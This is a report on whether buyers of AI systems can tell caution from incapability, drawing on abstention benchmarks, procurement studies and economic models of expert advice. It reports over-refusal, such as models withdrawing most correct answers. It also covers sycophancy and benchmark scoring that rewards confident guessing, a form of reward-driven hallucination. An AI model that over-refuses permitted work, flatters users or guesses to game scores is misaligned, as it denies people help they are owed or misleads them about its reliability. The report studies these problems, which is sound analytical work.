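# Can buyers tell cautious AI from incapable AI? Evidence from demos, benchmarks and procurement

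## Why caution and incapability look alike to a buyer

AI systems that answer questions, draft documents or handle customer requests sometimes reply "I don't know", decline the request, or pass it to a member of staff. This restraint leaves the job undone, but it is useful because the language models behind most such products also produce fluent, confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A company, city or hospital choosing between products cannot easily see why a system declined to answer. The system may have withheld a doubtful answer or had none to give, and the two cases look the same on the screen. A buyer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay more for the cautious system.

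In this report, abstention means giving no answer to a question, such as by saying "I don't know". Refusal means declining a request, whether for lack of knowledge or because a rule forbids it. Over-refusal means declining requests that the system could have handled correctly and safely. Deferral means passing a question or decision to a person or another system. Caution is holding back when the chance of being wrong is too high for the stakes, and incapability is having no good answer to give, whatever the stakes. Whether holding back counts as caution therefore depends on the use. An answer with an even chance of being right is welcome in a crossword but dangerous in a drug-dosing tool. Researchers often make fewer distinctions. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for all these forms of holding back, even a cautious answer with a disclaimer.

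*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) begins its history of the idea with Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to classify a case, and accept the penalty for declining, rather than risk an error.

### Three reasons for holding back

An AI system may decline a request because it lacks the knowledge, because a rule forbids the request, or because it lacks permission to act. For example, an employee might ask a payroll assistant to correct a colleague's tax code. The assistant may not have the information to determine the right code. Its operator may have barred it from discussing one employee's records with another. Or it may know the code and be allowed to discuss it, but lack permission to change the database. It could reply "I can't help with that" in all three cases. Fixing the first would take a better system or better documents, and fixing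 the second would involve reviewing the policy. In the third, an administrator may only need to grant access.

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining a little differently, into those that arise from the question, from the model's knowledge and from human values such as safety and privacy. Their scheme is meant for chat assistants and leaves out authority, which matters once a system can move money or edit records. But it includes a case that buyers easily miss, where even the most capable system should abstain because the question is ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, abstaining is the right response to such questions.

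When a model holds back, this can be a sign of caution or incapability only if the reason is a lack of knowledge. A refusal that follows a rule is evidence of neither, but such refusals also occur on questions that test only knowledge. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of where models' knowledge ends, graders classed 67% of the replies from one very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as policy refusals.

### Two abilities and four types of system

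Buyers tend to confuse how much a system can do with how well its decisions to answer match its chances of being right. A system that is right nine times in ten and reports 90% confidence every time has an excellent record, but its confidence reports don't help identify which answers are wrong.

AI systems fall into four types, depending on how capable they are and how well they predict their own errors. Every buyer wants a strong system that predicts its errors well. A strong system that predicts them poorly can be over-cautious, withholding answers it would get right, or over-confident, giving answers that are wrong. A weak system that predicts its errors well gives its few good answers and withholds the rest. A weak system that predicts them poorly gives wrong answers confidently or abstains almost at random.

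Real models fit these categories. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 leading models 524 test items and asked after most answers whether the model would keep or withdraw it. The main measure was the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, 39 percentage points, but ranked only ninth on accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score on the tasks and kept at least 95% of its answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 was an extreme case of the strong but over-cautious type. It scored 100% on four of the six groups of tasks but then withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, so its score on the tasks that gave credit for commitment looked like that of a much weaker model.

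Some weak models do abstain when they are uncertain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that smaller models can avoid hallucination this way too. In Cacioli's test, Gemma 3 12B ranked seventeenth on accuracy but eighth on the withdrawal measure. On *Know2Guess*, however, the similarly small Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have, while Qwen3-8B abstained on all of those but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered.

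Across the 20 models, the ranking by accuracy was roughly the reverse of the ranking by self-knowledge. This result may be unreliable, because each model took the test only once and a model that gets nearly everything right leaves few errors to measure. The same researcher had reported a perfect inverse relation among four small models in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), but withdrew it after finding that the automatic scorer had marked many right answers wrong. In the corrected results, the relation was weaker on one set of questions and absent on the other. It is safer to conclude that accuracy does not reliably predict either good or poor self-knowledge. Public rankings are consistent with this. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest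 hallucination rate, 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, so a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Specialists also fail to separate the two abilities. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. *KGHaluBench* interprets the equal scores as equal breadth of knowledge, but they don't establish that, because Llama abstained on nearly a third of the questions and might have answered some of them correctly.

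Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found a related confusion in research on training. They compared models trained to abstain with a filter that withholds the original model's low-confidence answers, at the same answer rate. The trained models made fewer errors mainly because they were better at answering, although the result looked like better judgement about when to abstain. When the filter used a good confidence estimate, about 84% of the questions declined under each approach were ones the original model would have got wrong.

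### Three systems and one hundred questions

A buyer's record can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. Systems A, B and C face the same 100 questions. Two standard measures are coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Plain accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly.

| | System A | System B | System C |
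|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 58 | 58 | 75 |
| Wrong answers given | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| Questions declined | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy | 96.7% | 96.7% | 75% |
| Plain accuracy | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Right answers if made to answer everything | 80 | 60 | 75 |

The buyer sees every row except the last. A and B are identical on those rows, although A withheld 22 correct answers and B withheld 2. C ranks first on plain accuracy despite making 25 errors, but only because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, plain accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. If A had to answer every question, it would score higher than C.

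Whether A was cautious or over-cautious depends on what an error costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose *k* points, where *k* is the error penalty. Answering its 40 declined questions would have brought A 22 − 18*k* points. That is a gain when *k* is below about 1.2 and a loss above it, so A was right to keep quiet where an error does twice the harm that a correct answer does good, and too timid where the two are equal. For B the sum is 2 − 38*k*, which turns negative once *k* passes 0.05. Almost no use of B would make those answers worth hearing, and that is incapability. (A test question that states its error penalty and the value of an abstention has an open rubric, and lets a system adjust to the stakes.)

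B is nonetheless better at predicting when it will be wrong. Of the 40 answers it withheld, 38 would have been wrong, compared with 18 of the 40 that A withheld. B is a weak system that rarely withholds a correct answer, while A is a strong one that withholds too many for low-stakes work. A buyer might reasonably want either, at different prices.

Selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that a system gets right, is not enough on its own to compare systems. A system can raise it by answering only the questions it finds easiest. It is undefined for a system that never answers, because the formula in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) would divide by zero. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most sure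 of, but these scores don't show whether it would.

### What each stage of a purchase shows

Organisations often buy software in stages. The buyer issues a request for proposals, which sets out its needs and invites bids, then scores the bids and watches demos from the leading vendors. It may phone the vendors' existing customers and run a pilot (a trial of the product on its own work) before signing a contract. Many purchases skip some of these steps. City employees interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study of seven US cities, described cities acquiring cheap and free AI tools through purchasing cards, with no call for bids.

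Buyers can see almost nothing of a system's restraint in a written bid. Evaluators in one of those cities gave each bid 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The cities' technical reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility, but typically not whether the system worked, because buyers of ordinary software assume that it does. Buyers who do ask about performance may learn little. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed for US local governments, and 21 of them gave no performance results. One vendor offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Such a figure means little without the coverage, because system A's vendor could truthfully advertise either 97% or 58%.

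Demos make caution look like a weakness. Ten questions drawn at random from the hundred would produce, on average, four abstentions from A and two or three errors from C. Everyone in the room would notice the abstentions, but only someone who already knew the answers would notice the errors. A vendor who chooses the questions can avoid both. Demos also leave room for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement), since the person typing the questions may also be the person who decides whether to buy. In *Detecting AI Vaporware*, a buyer's guide from a Caltech training centre, Beaudoin and Krause (2025) tell buyers that a demo team which defers questions to its developers is not ready. Their advice concerns the vendor's staff, but a buyer who applied the same rule to the product would mark down every system that defers.

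Reference calls, which First AI Movers includes in its buying advice, let buyers hear from customers who have used the system for longer, though the vendor picks those customers. They can describe how often the system declined to answer and which errors came to light, but will seldom know whether it could have correctly answered the questions it declined.

A pilot is the buyer's best opportunity to tell caution from incapability, and Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises public buyers to require a paid one to test vendors' claims. During the pilot, the buyer can run a difficulty check by finding out whether a competent expert could have answered a question that the system declined. This takes expert time, so the buyer has to plan for it. First AI Movers suggests two to three weeks per vendor and success metrics such as accuracy, time saved and user satisfaction. Each abstention immediately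 reduces the time saved, but an error doesn't count against the vendor if nobody catches it during the pilot.

Some buyers get no such trial. The cities in *Legacy Procurement Practices* had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind vendors' paywalls, so they saw a system's restraint only after agreeing on the price. They often did not renegotiate afterwards.

### Why the seller knows more

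A seller can test its system on thousands of questions with known answers and inspect the answers the system withheld, but a buyer can do this only with the right access. In many designs, the seller also sets how cautious the system is. The filter that Zhang and colleagues describe withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, and moving the threshold changes the coverage, or share of questions answered, without changing the model. A buyer who sees 60% coverage cannot tell whether it reflects the model's limits or the seller's choice of threshold.

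Sellers have reasons to withhold such information. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they wrote to a government might become public and reach a competitor. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) adds that public purchasers often lack the capacity to evaluate systems or negotiate with large technology firms, while vendors invoke trade secrecy. But many vendors build on another company's model and told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not see its training data or inner workings either.

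In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) apply the economic theory of markets with hidden quality to AI. They note that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or even after use, and that providers generally gain by revealing favourable facts and hiding the rest. Abstention makes quality even harder to verify. A wrong answer may come to light when a customer complains or a figure fails to add up, but a needless abstention leaves no such trace. A buyer could use system A for years without learning of the 22 right answers it withheld.

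## What formal models predict

Economists have long modelled sales and advice where one side knows more than the other. Their models can help predict whether an AI vendor gains by making its system more cautious. The simplest calculation concerns the demo.

### How much a short demo can reveal

If a system answers every question and gets 5% of its answers wrong, a demo of ten random questions has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^10). Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 questions. If the audience notices only half of all errors, the chance that it spots at least one in a ten-question demo falls to about 22%.

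An error-free demo is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that errs on 1% of questions answers ten without an error about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the first system. A buyer who first thought the two equally likely should, after an error-free demo, put the chance of having the better one at only 60%. Abstentions show up much faster, since a system that declines one question in five will decline at least one of ten in 89% of demos.

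These figures assume that the questions are a random sample of the buyer's work. A seller who chooses the questions can make a system look far better. If the system is right three times in four, the seller needs to try only 13 or 14 questions on average to find ten that it answers correctly. The buyer never sees the hard questions, so a cautious system has nothing to decline and looks just like a reckless one.

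Buyers could trust a demo less because the seller chose what to show, but sellers can plan for that. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who can leave out evidence and a receiver who cannot tell how much there was. A nearly optimal strategy for the sender is to claim a quality, possibly an inflated one, and then show evidence that looks typical of that quality. By this logic, the seller of a reckless system might stage an "I don't know" to make the system look cautious. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites work suggesting that people are not sceptical enough of selected evidence, so real audiences may be easier to mislead than the model's receiver.

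### Experts who could say "I don't know"

Longer demos would give buyers more data but would not give anyone a reason to admit ignorance. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models whether human experts will admit they don't know an answer, and a later version on policy advice appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020. In the model, a decision-maker, here the buyer, asks an expert a question with two possible answers. Experts are good or bad, and questions are solvable or unsolvable. A good expert learns the answer to every solvable question, and so knows which questions are unsolvable, while a bad expert learns nothing. The buyer knows how common each kind of expert and question is, but not which kinds they are facing.

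The expert gives an answer or says "I don't know", and the buyer acts on the reply. The buyer may then check something before forming an opinion of the expert. Experts want the buyer to think they are good, and in the basic version that is all they care about.

Honest admissions of ignorance help the buyer avoid rash decisions. In the model, the true answer is 0 or 1, and the buyer picks an action anywhere from 0 to 1. The payoff is 1 minus the squared distance between the action and the answer. If both answers are equally likely and the buyer knows nothing more, the best action is 0.5, which has a payoff of 0.75. Choosing 0 or 1 by coin flip has an average payoff of only 0.5.

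Now suppose half of experts are good, 40% of questions are solvable, and the two answers are equally likely. Out of 100 cases, the expert knows the answer in 20. In another 30 the expert is good but the question is unsolvable, and in the remaining 50 the expert is bad. If all experts are honest and the buyer expects this, the buyer hears "I don't know" in 80 cases, 30 of them from good experts. Hearing it therefore lowers the buyer's estimate of the chance that the expert is good from 0.5 to 30/80, or 0.375.

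If the buyer later checks whether answers were right, an expert who doesn't know the answer does better by guessing. Half of guesses are right, and because the buyer expects only informed experts to answer, a right guess convinces the buyer that the expert is certainly good. A wrong guess reveals that the expert didn't know, which at worst leaves the buyer's probability that the expert is good at 0.375, the same as after an honest admission. The expected probability after guessing is therefore at least 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.69, compared with 0.375 for honesty. Experts who don't know will therefore guess instead of admitting it.

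The same reasoning holds for any mix of experts and questions, because a wrong guess never looks worse than an admission and a right one looks better. It depends on a restriction that Backus and Little place on the buyer's beliefs. When the buyer checks only answers, a bad expert and a good expert with an unsolvable question face the same choice, so the buyer has no grounds for thinking that bad experts guess more often. Real buyers may still write off anyone who gives a wrong answer. In this example, a guess would then be worth 0.5, which is still more than the 0.375 for an admission. But if 80% of experts were good, saying "I don't know" would leave an expert's standing at about 0.71, and such harsh buyers could keep all experts from guessing. Backus and Little acknowledge that such equilibria sometimes exist, but consider the beliefs behind them fragile.

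Guessing also makes a right answer weaker evidence that an expert is good. In the example, if every uninformed expert guesses, 60 answers in 100 are right, and 35 of those come from good experts. A right answer then raises the probability that an expert is good from 0.5 to only 0.58. The buyer's decisions are worth 0.76 on average, compared with 0.80 if experts were honest and 0.75 with no expert. Guessing therefore removes four-fifths of the value that honest advice would add.

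### What a difficulty check changes

Backus and Little propose that the buyer check afterwards how difficult the question was. This works because only good experts know which questions are unsolvable.

If a good expert admits ignorance on an unsolvable question, the buyer learns from the check that nobody could have known, and the expert's standing stays at 0.5. If the expert guesses, the buyer learns that the question was unsolvable and concludes that the expert is bad. Good experts therefore have a strong incentive to be honest.

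Bad experts take a risk whether they guess or admit ignorance. If they say "I don't know", there is a 40% chance that the question was solvable, which exposes them, and a 60% chance that it was not, which leaves them at 0.5. Admitting ignorance is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the buyer also checks answers, a guess succeeds only when the question was solvable and the guess was right, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case bad experts, too, do better by admitting ignorance.

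A difficulty check alone is not enough. If nobody checks the answers and experts care only about their standing, an expert who knows the answer gains nothing by giving it instead of a wrong one. The buyer can then learn from the reply whether the question was solvable, but nothing about the answer. Even a very slight concern for the outcome fixes this, because informed experts then prefer to report what they know. However, a bad expert's guess, right or wrong, now succeeds whenever the question was solvable, and is worth 0.4.

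The table shows the expert's expected standing in the example, if the buyer expects everyone to be honest.

| What the buyer checks | Bad expert admits | Bad expert guesses | Good expert admits (unsolvable question) | Good expert guesses (unsolvable question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.375 | at least 0.69 | 0.375 | at least 0.69 |
| Difficulty only, with slight concern for the outcome | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
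| Difficulty and answers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the middle row, good experts stay honest but bad ones do not. According to Backus and Little's formula, bad experts in this example would end up guessing 20% of the time. Both types would be completely honest only if at most a third of questions were solvable, or at most half if the buyer also checked answers.

The more questions a competent expert could answer, the more damaging it is to say "I don't know", and the more tempting it is for bad experts to guess. Backus and Little show that, over some range, making questions easier can even lead to worse decisions, because the harm from extra guessing exceeds the benefit of extra knowledge. Similarly, an AI evaluation with only answerable questions would make every abstention look like incapability.

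Backus and Little compare the difficulty check to peer review, in which other experts judge whether a question was answerable, and suggest that companies have experts managed by other experts. An AI buyer would similarly need a specialist to review the questions that the system declined. But the good experts in their model can answer every solvable question, which real systems can't do. In the earlier invented example, system A, the strong system, declined 40 questions and would have got 18 of them wrong. A specialist might know the answers to all 18, and the check would then count those abstentions against A, although A was right not to guess. Backus and Little report that their main results also hold when competence and difficulty vary by degrees. Still, a difficulty check measures whether someone better could have answered, and a buyer also needs to know whether this system should have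 tried.

### When reputation makes advisers too cautious

Other models predict the opposite problem. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an adviser who can recommend a risky project or play safe. Everyone sees when a recommended project fails, but nobody finds out when the adviser passes over one that would have succeeded. The adviser therefore turns down projects that the organisation would want, even though both have the same aims. The cheapest remedy in the model is to protect advisers after a failure. A bonus for success goes mostly to confident advisers who would have recommended the project anyway, whereas protection after failure goes disproportionately to advisers in the doubtful cases that the organisation wants to encourage.

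The two models disagree because holding back reveals different things about the expert in each. In Backus and Little's model, bad experts are more often ignorant, so saying "I don't know" lowers an expert's standing. In Lukyanov and colleagues' model, able and less able advisers play safe equally often, so playing safe leaves their standing unchanged, while a marginal recommendation lowers it on average. A demo resembles the first model because the buyer asks a question and sees that the AI doesn't answer it. An AI system that scans invoices and flags suspicious ones is closer to the second, because a false alarm attracts attention and an unflagged invoice does not.

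In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) describes how experts can also avoid scrutiny by answering vaguely. An expert can say "take the action" or add a condition under which to take it. The condition makes a competent expert's advice more accurate, but it also lets the client learn whether the expert is competent. Experts who would lose more from a bad result than they would gain from a good one may leave the condition out. A vendor that will keep its contract unless something goes wrong is in this position, and might prefer vague answers to either precise ones or open abstention.

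A vendor's position may also change over time. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) suggests that unknown experts may take risks to build a record and become cautious once they have one. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) find that as advisers' reputations rise, they demand stronger evidence before recommending something, as long as failures reveal at least as much about ability as successes do. If AI vendors behave the same way, buyers should expect the most overconfident products from newcomers and more needless abstention from established firms.

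### Hidden quality and costly signals

So far the expert has only wanted to look good. Prices add another problem, which *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates with used cars. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and buyers will pay only 0.75. Lowering the price drives out the best of the remaining cars, so buyers still won't pay it, and no cars are sold at any price.

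Akerlof's argument applies better to restraint alone than to AI quality as a whole, because the AI market has not collapsed and buyers can observe much of what a system can do. If testing a system's confidence costs money, and withholding doubtful answers makes the product look weaker, a vendor that cannot charge more for either has reason to drop both. Unlike the owner of a good car in Akerlof's example, the vendor can stay in the market by lowering the confidence threshold and selling the same model as a product that answers more often.

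An accuracy benchmark might not prevent this. Erlei and colleagues simulated a lemons market for AI in which some low-quality systems match the good ones on measurable accuracy but are worse on another component of quality. Restraint could be such a component.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when sellers can prove hidden quality by doing something costly. In its example, weaker workers produce 1 and stronger workers produce 2. A unit of education costs a weaker worker 1 and a stronger worker 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, and 1 to everyone else. If the required amount is 1.5, stronger workers net 1.25 by studying, which is more than the 1 they would get otherwise. Weaker workers would net only 0.5, so they don't study. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make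 the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

Abstention fails Spence's condition that a signal must be harder for weaker types to send, because weaker systems give up fewer right answers when they abstain. System A gave up 22 right answers by abstaining, and the weaker system B gave up only 2. A system that would get every question wrong could decline them all without giving up any right answers.

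Restraint works as a signal only if the vendor combines it with something that is expensive for vendors of weak systems, such as answering many questions. Suppose a buyer offers an extra $15,000 to any vendor that promises to answer at least 80 of 100 questions and to pay $1,000 for each wrong answer. A and B must each answer 20 of the 40 questions they had declined. If those 20 are typical of the 40, A makes 11 errors in total and B makes 21. A's vendor gains $4,000 and B's loses $6,000, so only A's vendor would accept. Without the minimum, both vendors could stop at 60 answers, pay for two errors each and collect the $15,000. A buyer therefore learns little from an error penalty unless the vendor also commits to answering a minimum number of questions. Warranties like this, and certificates, raise other problems, such as who decides what counts as an error.

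Under Backus and Little's model, a system may also be able to signal competence by declining the questions that nobody could answer. On a test with five answerable and five unanswerable questions, a system that couldn't tell them apart and declined five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of declining the right five. A capable system would find this much easier, although it might also have learned to recognise the test.

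Signals can also be wasteful. If half of the workers in Spence's example are weak, employers who cannot tell them apart pay everyone 1.5. With an education requirement of 1.5, stronger workers end up with 1.25 and weaker ones with 1, so both groups are worse off than if nobody had signalled. An elaborate test of restraint could likewise cost good vendors more than they gain from being recognised.

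### How well the models fit AI vendors

In Backus and Little's model, an expert sees the question and then decides whether to guess. An AI vendor mostly decides in advance, through training and settings that apply to thousands of questions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) has a model closer to this, in which vendors commit to rules for how their systems will converse, and a user observes the rules and picks one vendor. The user does about as well as with a single perfectly aligned system, under an assumption about how well the vendors as a group are aligned with the user.

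This is encouraging, but it assumes that users can see the rules. Real buyers see only a sample of answers, and in a demo that sample is small. Vendors may also use more than one rule. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) distinguishes providers that apply one public rule to everyone from those that treat users differently depending on their accounts. A vendor of the second kind could set a lower confidence threshold for demos than for paying customers, or the reverse.

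Buyers who compare two systems side by side may do better than the older models imply. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge choosing between a chatbot that has the relevant information and one that has none. The judge has a rough idea of the answer and can reject any reply too far from it. If the judge chose at random between two plausible replies, the uninformed chatbot would do best with safe, middling answers that fit what the judge already believes, a form of sycophancy. But if the judge leans towards the more surprising of two plausible replies, that advantage disappears, and the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth.

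How often the judge picks correctly depends on the judge's own knowledge. On a scale from −1 to 1, a judge whose rough idea may be off by as much as 1 picks the informed chatbot 67% of the time. A judge whose idea is never off by more than 0.1 does so 95% of the time. The model supports giving truthful answers but offers no support for abstaining, because the judge must choose one of the chatbots and both must answer, so an uninformed chatbot always makes something up.

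Backus and Little's buyer sees only one answer, but buyers who use a system for months see many, which considerably weakens the case for guessing. Suppose the buyer in their example checked the responses to 100 questions. An honest, capable vendor would get 40 right and none wrong, and would decline 60. A capable vendor that guesses would get about 70 right and 30 wrong. An incapable vendor that answered 40 questions to imitate the honest one would get about 20 of them wrong. The buyer could easily tell all three apart, so guessing would no longer make a weak vendor look strong. However, a buyer who counted only right answers would still choose the capable guesser over the honest vendor. The buyer also couldn't tell A from B, however many responses they checked, because the two have the same visible record.

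Experts judged on a long record do not always benefit from honesty either. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) recounts a result by Bayarri and DeGroot on experts who gain influence as their predictions come true. These experts report their real beliefs only if the value they place on influence grows as its logarithm.

Repeat business gives vendors a more direct reason to be careful. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms that buy answers from AI developers, check them and resell them. Customers can't see how much checking a firm does, but they leave for good after a hallucination. Firms check if they value future sales enough, and do no checking at all if they don't value them. When firms do check, customers pay a price above cost, because otherwise a firm would lose nothing when a customer left. Firms check more when more customers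 have a lot at stake. In the numerical example, high-stakes customers gain 3 from a right answer and lose 10 from a hallucination. Once these customers make up about a quarter of the market, firms do best to switch to a more expensive AI model that hallucinates 13% of the time before checking, instead of 20%.

Spence deliberately left such reputations out because his job seekers enter the market too rarely to build them. Large AI vendors sell to the same customers for years, so Iyidogan and Ozkes make the more realistic assumption. But in their model customers notice every hallucination, and the threat of losing a customer weakens if most errors go unnoticed. Firms in the model also always answer. If customers noticed abstentions more readily than errors, and left because of them, repeat business would push vendors towards guessing.

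Some economists doubt that reputation helps at all in markets like this. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) modelled a case where an adviser's wish to look good today destroys the entire value of the relationship. They also showed that the loss is avoidable when everyone involved considers the long term. *When is Reputation Bad?* traces the effect to two conditions. Customers can leave, and they might take anything the adviser does to keep them as a sign of a bad adviser. In *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025), by contrast, an uninformed recommender's concern for reputation never benefits the consumer and can shut down the market, even when the consumer considers the long term.

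## What benchmark scores reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The testers know the right answers and count every error, which avoids one weakness of a demo. But checking answers did not stop the experts in Backus and Little's model from guessing, and most popular benchmarks also reward guessing.

### Why guessing wins

The usual headline score is plain accuracy, which gives an abstention the same 0 as an error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this rule. However unsure a model is, at least one possible answer has some chance *p* of being right. Giving that answer earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better even if *p* is tiny.

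OpenAI gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. The correct answers would raise its accuracy score, and the errors would lower it no more than blank answers would.

The result also holds for systems that search the web before answering. Search leaves fewer questions in doubt, but OpenAI points out that the scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

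The proof is about scores, which developers could choose to ignore. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't ignore them, because benchmark results guide which training data, model designs and training methods they choose. This is plausible, but the researchers do not measure how much hallucination in current models comes from these incentives. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they know the industry's practices well but have some interest in blaming the tests.

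### How ten popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards prominent in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Some were multiple-choice exams without that option, and others checked a model's answer to a maths problem against the correct one. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, runs tests on the model's proposed fix for a software fault. A model that says it cannot find the fault scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

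The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders to mark replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a poor reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

AI graders can also make guessing more attractive. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as right, even in mathematics.

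Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests did reward abstention. HELM, a large collection of evaluations, included one with questions such as which of two people seen fleeing an explosion had planted the bomb, given only their religions. The correct answer was that nobody could tell. But this test was on HELM's safety leaderboard, and the survey covered the capabilities leaderboard, which HELM listed first. The survey is therefore better evidence about the scores that get the most attention than about all available tests.

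One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain why this cannot replace counting errors. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. Its users would still receive only wrong answers, and some would ignore the 0% confidence ratings.

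### How sure a system should be before it answers

Benchmarks can discourage guessing with an error penalty *L* (the *k* in the example of systems A, B and C), while a right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If a system has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*. The system should therefore answer only if

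*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, 3 points to 75%, and 9 points to 90%. A quarter-point penalty gives a threshold of 20%, which is the chance of guessing correctly among five options, so blind guessing on a five-option question neither gains nor loses points on average. Exams for people have long used similar rules, and OpenAI mentions several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE as examples.

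A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstentions instead of penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of 3 is equivalent to giving 75% credit for an abstention and nothing for an error. In general, a penalty of *L* is equivalent to an abstention credit of *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts the credit scheme into the penalty scheme, so both rank systems in the same order.

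No single penalty for wrong answers suits every buyer. If a benchmark publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, buyers can recalculate the scores with a penalty that fits their own work. But the system might have answered differently if it had known the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. In their experiment, these rubrics rewarded a method of reducing hallucinations that had lowered plain accuracy.

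### A small penalty can reverse a ranking

In 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The table shows how many points each model would earn per 100 questions under different penalties.

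| Error penalty | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A system that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 15.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model on plain accuracy, but it also makes 49 more errors per 100 questions. If a benchmark deducts more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for each error, the newer model scores higher. A buyer has reason to prefer o4-mini only if getting one more right answer matters more to them than avoiding about 24 errors.

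With a penalty of 1, both models score below a system that never answers. The newer model abstained on more than half of the questions but still answered too many for this penalty, since only 46% of its answers were right and it needed 50% to break even. It outscores a system that never answers only if the penalty is below about 0.85, and o4-mini does so only if the penalty is below 0.32.

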